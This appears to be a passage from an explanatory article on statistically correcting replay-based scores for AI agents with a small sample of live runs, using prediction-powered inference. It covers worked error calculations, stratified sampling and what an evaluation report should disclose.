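Suppose 1,000 replay scores average 0.70, and 50 live runs score 0.12 lower on average than their replays, with the differences having a standard deviation of 0.4. The shop would see roughly this if replay passed seven tasks that failed live and failed one that passed live. The estimate is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58. If the replay scores are passes and failures, their standard deviation, s_f, is 0.46, and the standard error of the estimate is √(0.16/50 + 0.21/1000), or 0.058. The 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.69.

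The 50 live runs alone would have had a standard error of 0.070, so the correction is only modestly better. Without replay, the shop would have needed about 71 live runs to do equally well. More replays would hardly help, since even 100,000 would lower the error only to 0.057. To halve the error, the shop would need about 250 live runs.

The general method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) develop it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for any situation with many easily obtained predictions and few reliable measurements, and they trace the formula for averages to survey statistics. Like the doubly robust estimator, it adds a correction to a prediction, using the cases where the true result is known.

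The gain depends on how closely replay and live results agree from task to task. If both have the same standard deviation, the correction improves on live runs alone only when their correlation ρ is above 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) avoids losses from weak predictions by giving them less weight. With the best weight, n live runs are worth about

n / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

live runs without replay. In the shop's case, ρ is about 0.65, so its 50 runs would be worth about 84. They would be worth 52 at a correlation of 0.2 and 219 at 0.9. The formula also fits a simulation by Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, in which 500 reliable labels and 1,000 predictions with a correlation of 0.9 were worth about 1,100 reliable labels.

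Such high correlations may be hard to reach for agents, because even two live runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used the method to combine simulated and real robot trials. They needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials as a result, but they describe one case where the simulation was too inaccurate to help.

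The live tasks have to be a random sample. If the shop checks only tasks where every call had a recording, it won't detect the errors that missing recordings cause. But it can check some groups of tasks more often than others if it weights each group by its share of all tasks. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 in 600 tasks and 0.6 in the other 400. Using 17 live runs on the first group and 33 on the second would lower the error of the correction from about 0.058 to 0.051.

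If replay is already accurate, the correction makes the estimate worse. *proxymate* (2026), which presents software for checking such substitute measures, proves this. In the example, an unbiased replay would have a standard error of 0.015 without the correction. But 50 live runs can't show that replay is unbiased. Even if the average difference were zero, the data would be compatible with a bias of up to 0.11 in either direction.

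### What a report should state

Readers can judge a replayed score only if they know how it came about. For the shop, a sufficient statement might look like this.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Which parts were live | The model and the grader ran live. Tool results and customer messages were recordings from October. |
| How often calls had no recording | 2% of calls, affecting 18% of tasks. The program returned an error each time. |
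| How many live checks were made | 50 tasks chosen at random, one live run each. The average difference was −0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.4. |
| For which changes replay was validated | Changes to the wording of the agent's prompt, with the same model and tools. |

The share of tasks with a missing recording matters more than the share of calls. If 2% of calls have no recording and each task takes ten calls, about 18% of tasks will be affected. If all of those tasks failed in the replay, missing recordings could have lowered the score by up to 18 points.

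For branches, a report also needs to state the number of continuations per arm, the model that finished the runs, and how often restored states matched the original. That rate means little unless the report says what had to match, because Liu and Lu's count of reproduced runs depended heavily on the matching criterion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say researchers should decide in advance how much disagreement they will accept.

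The report should list the validated changes because a correction applies only to the agent that produced the live runs. If the shop switches to a model that makes more unrecorded calls, the same recordings may underestimate the model's success instead of overestimating it. Subtracting the old 0.12 would then increase the error, so the shop would need new live runs with the new model.
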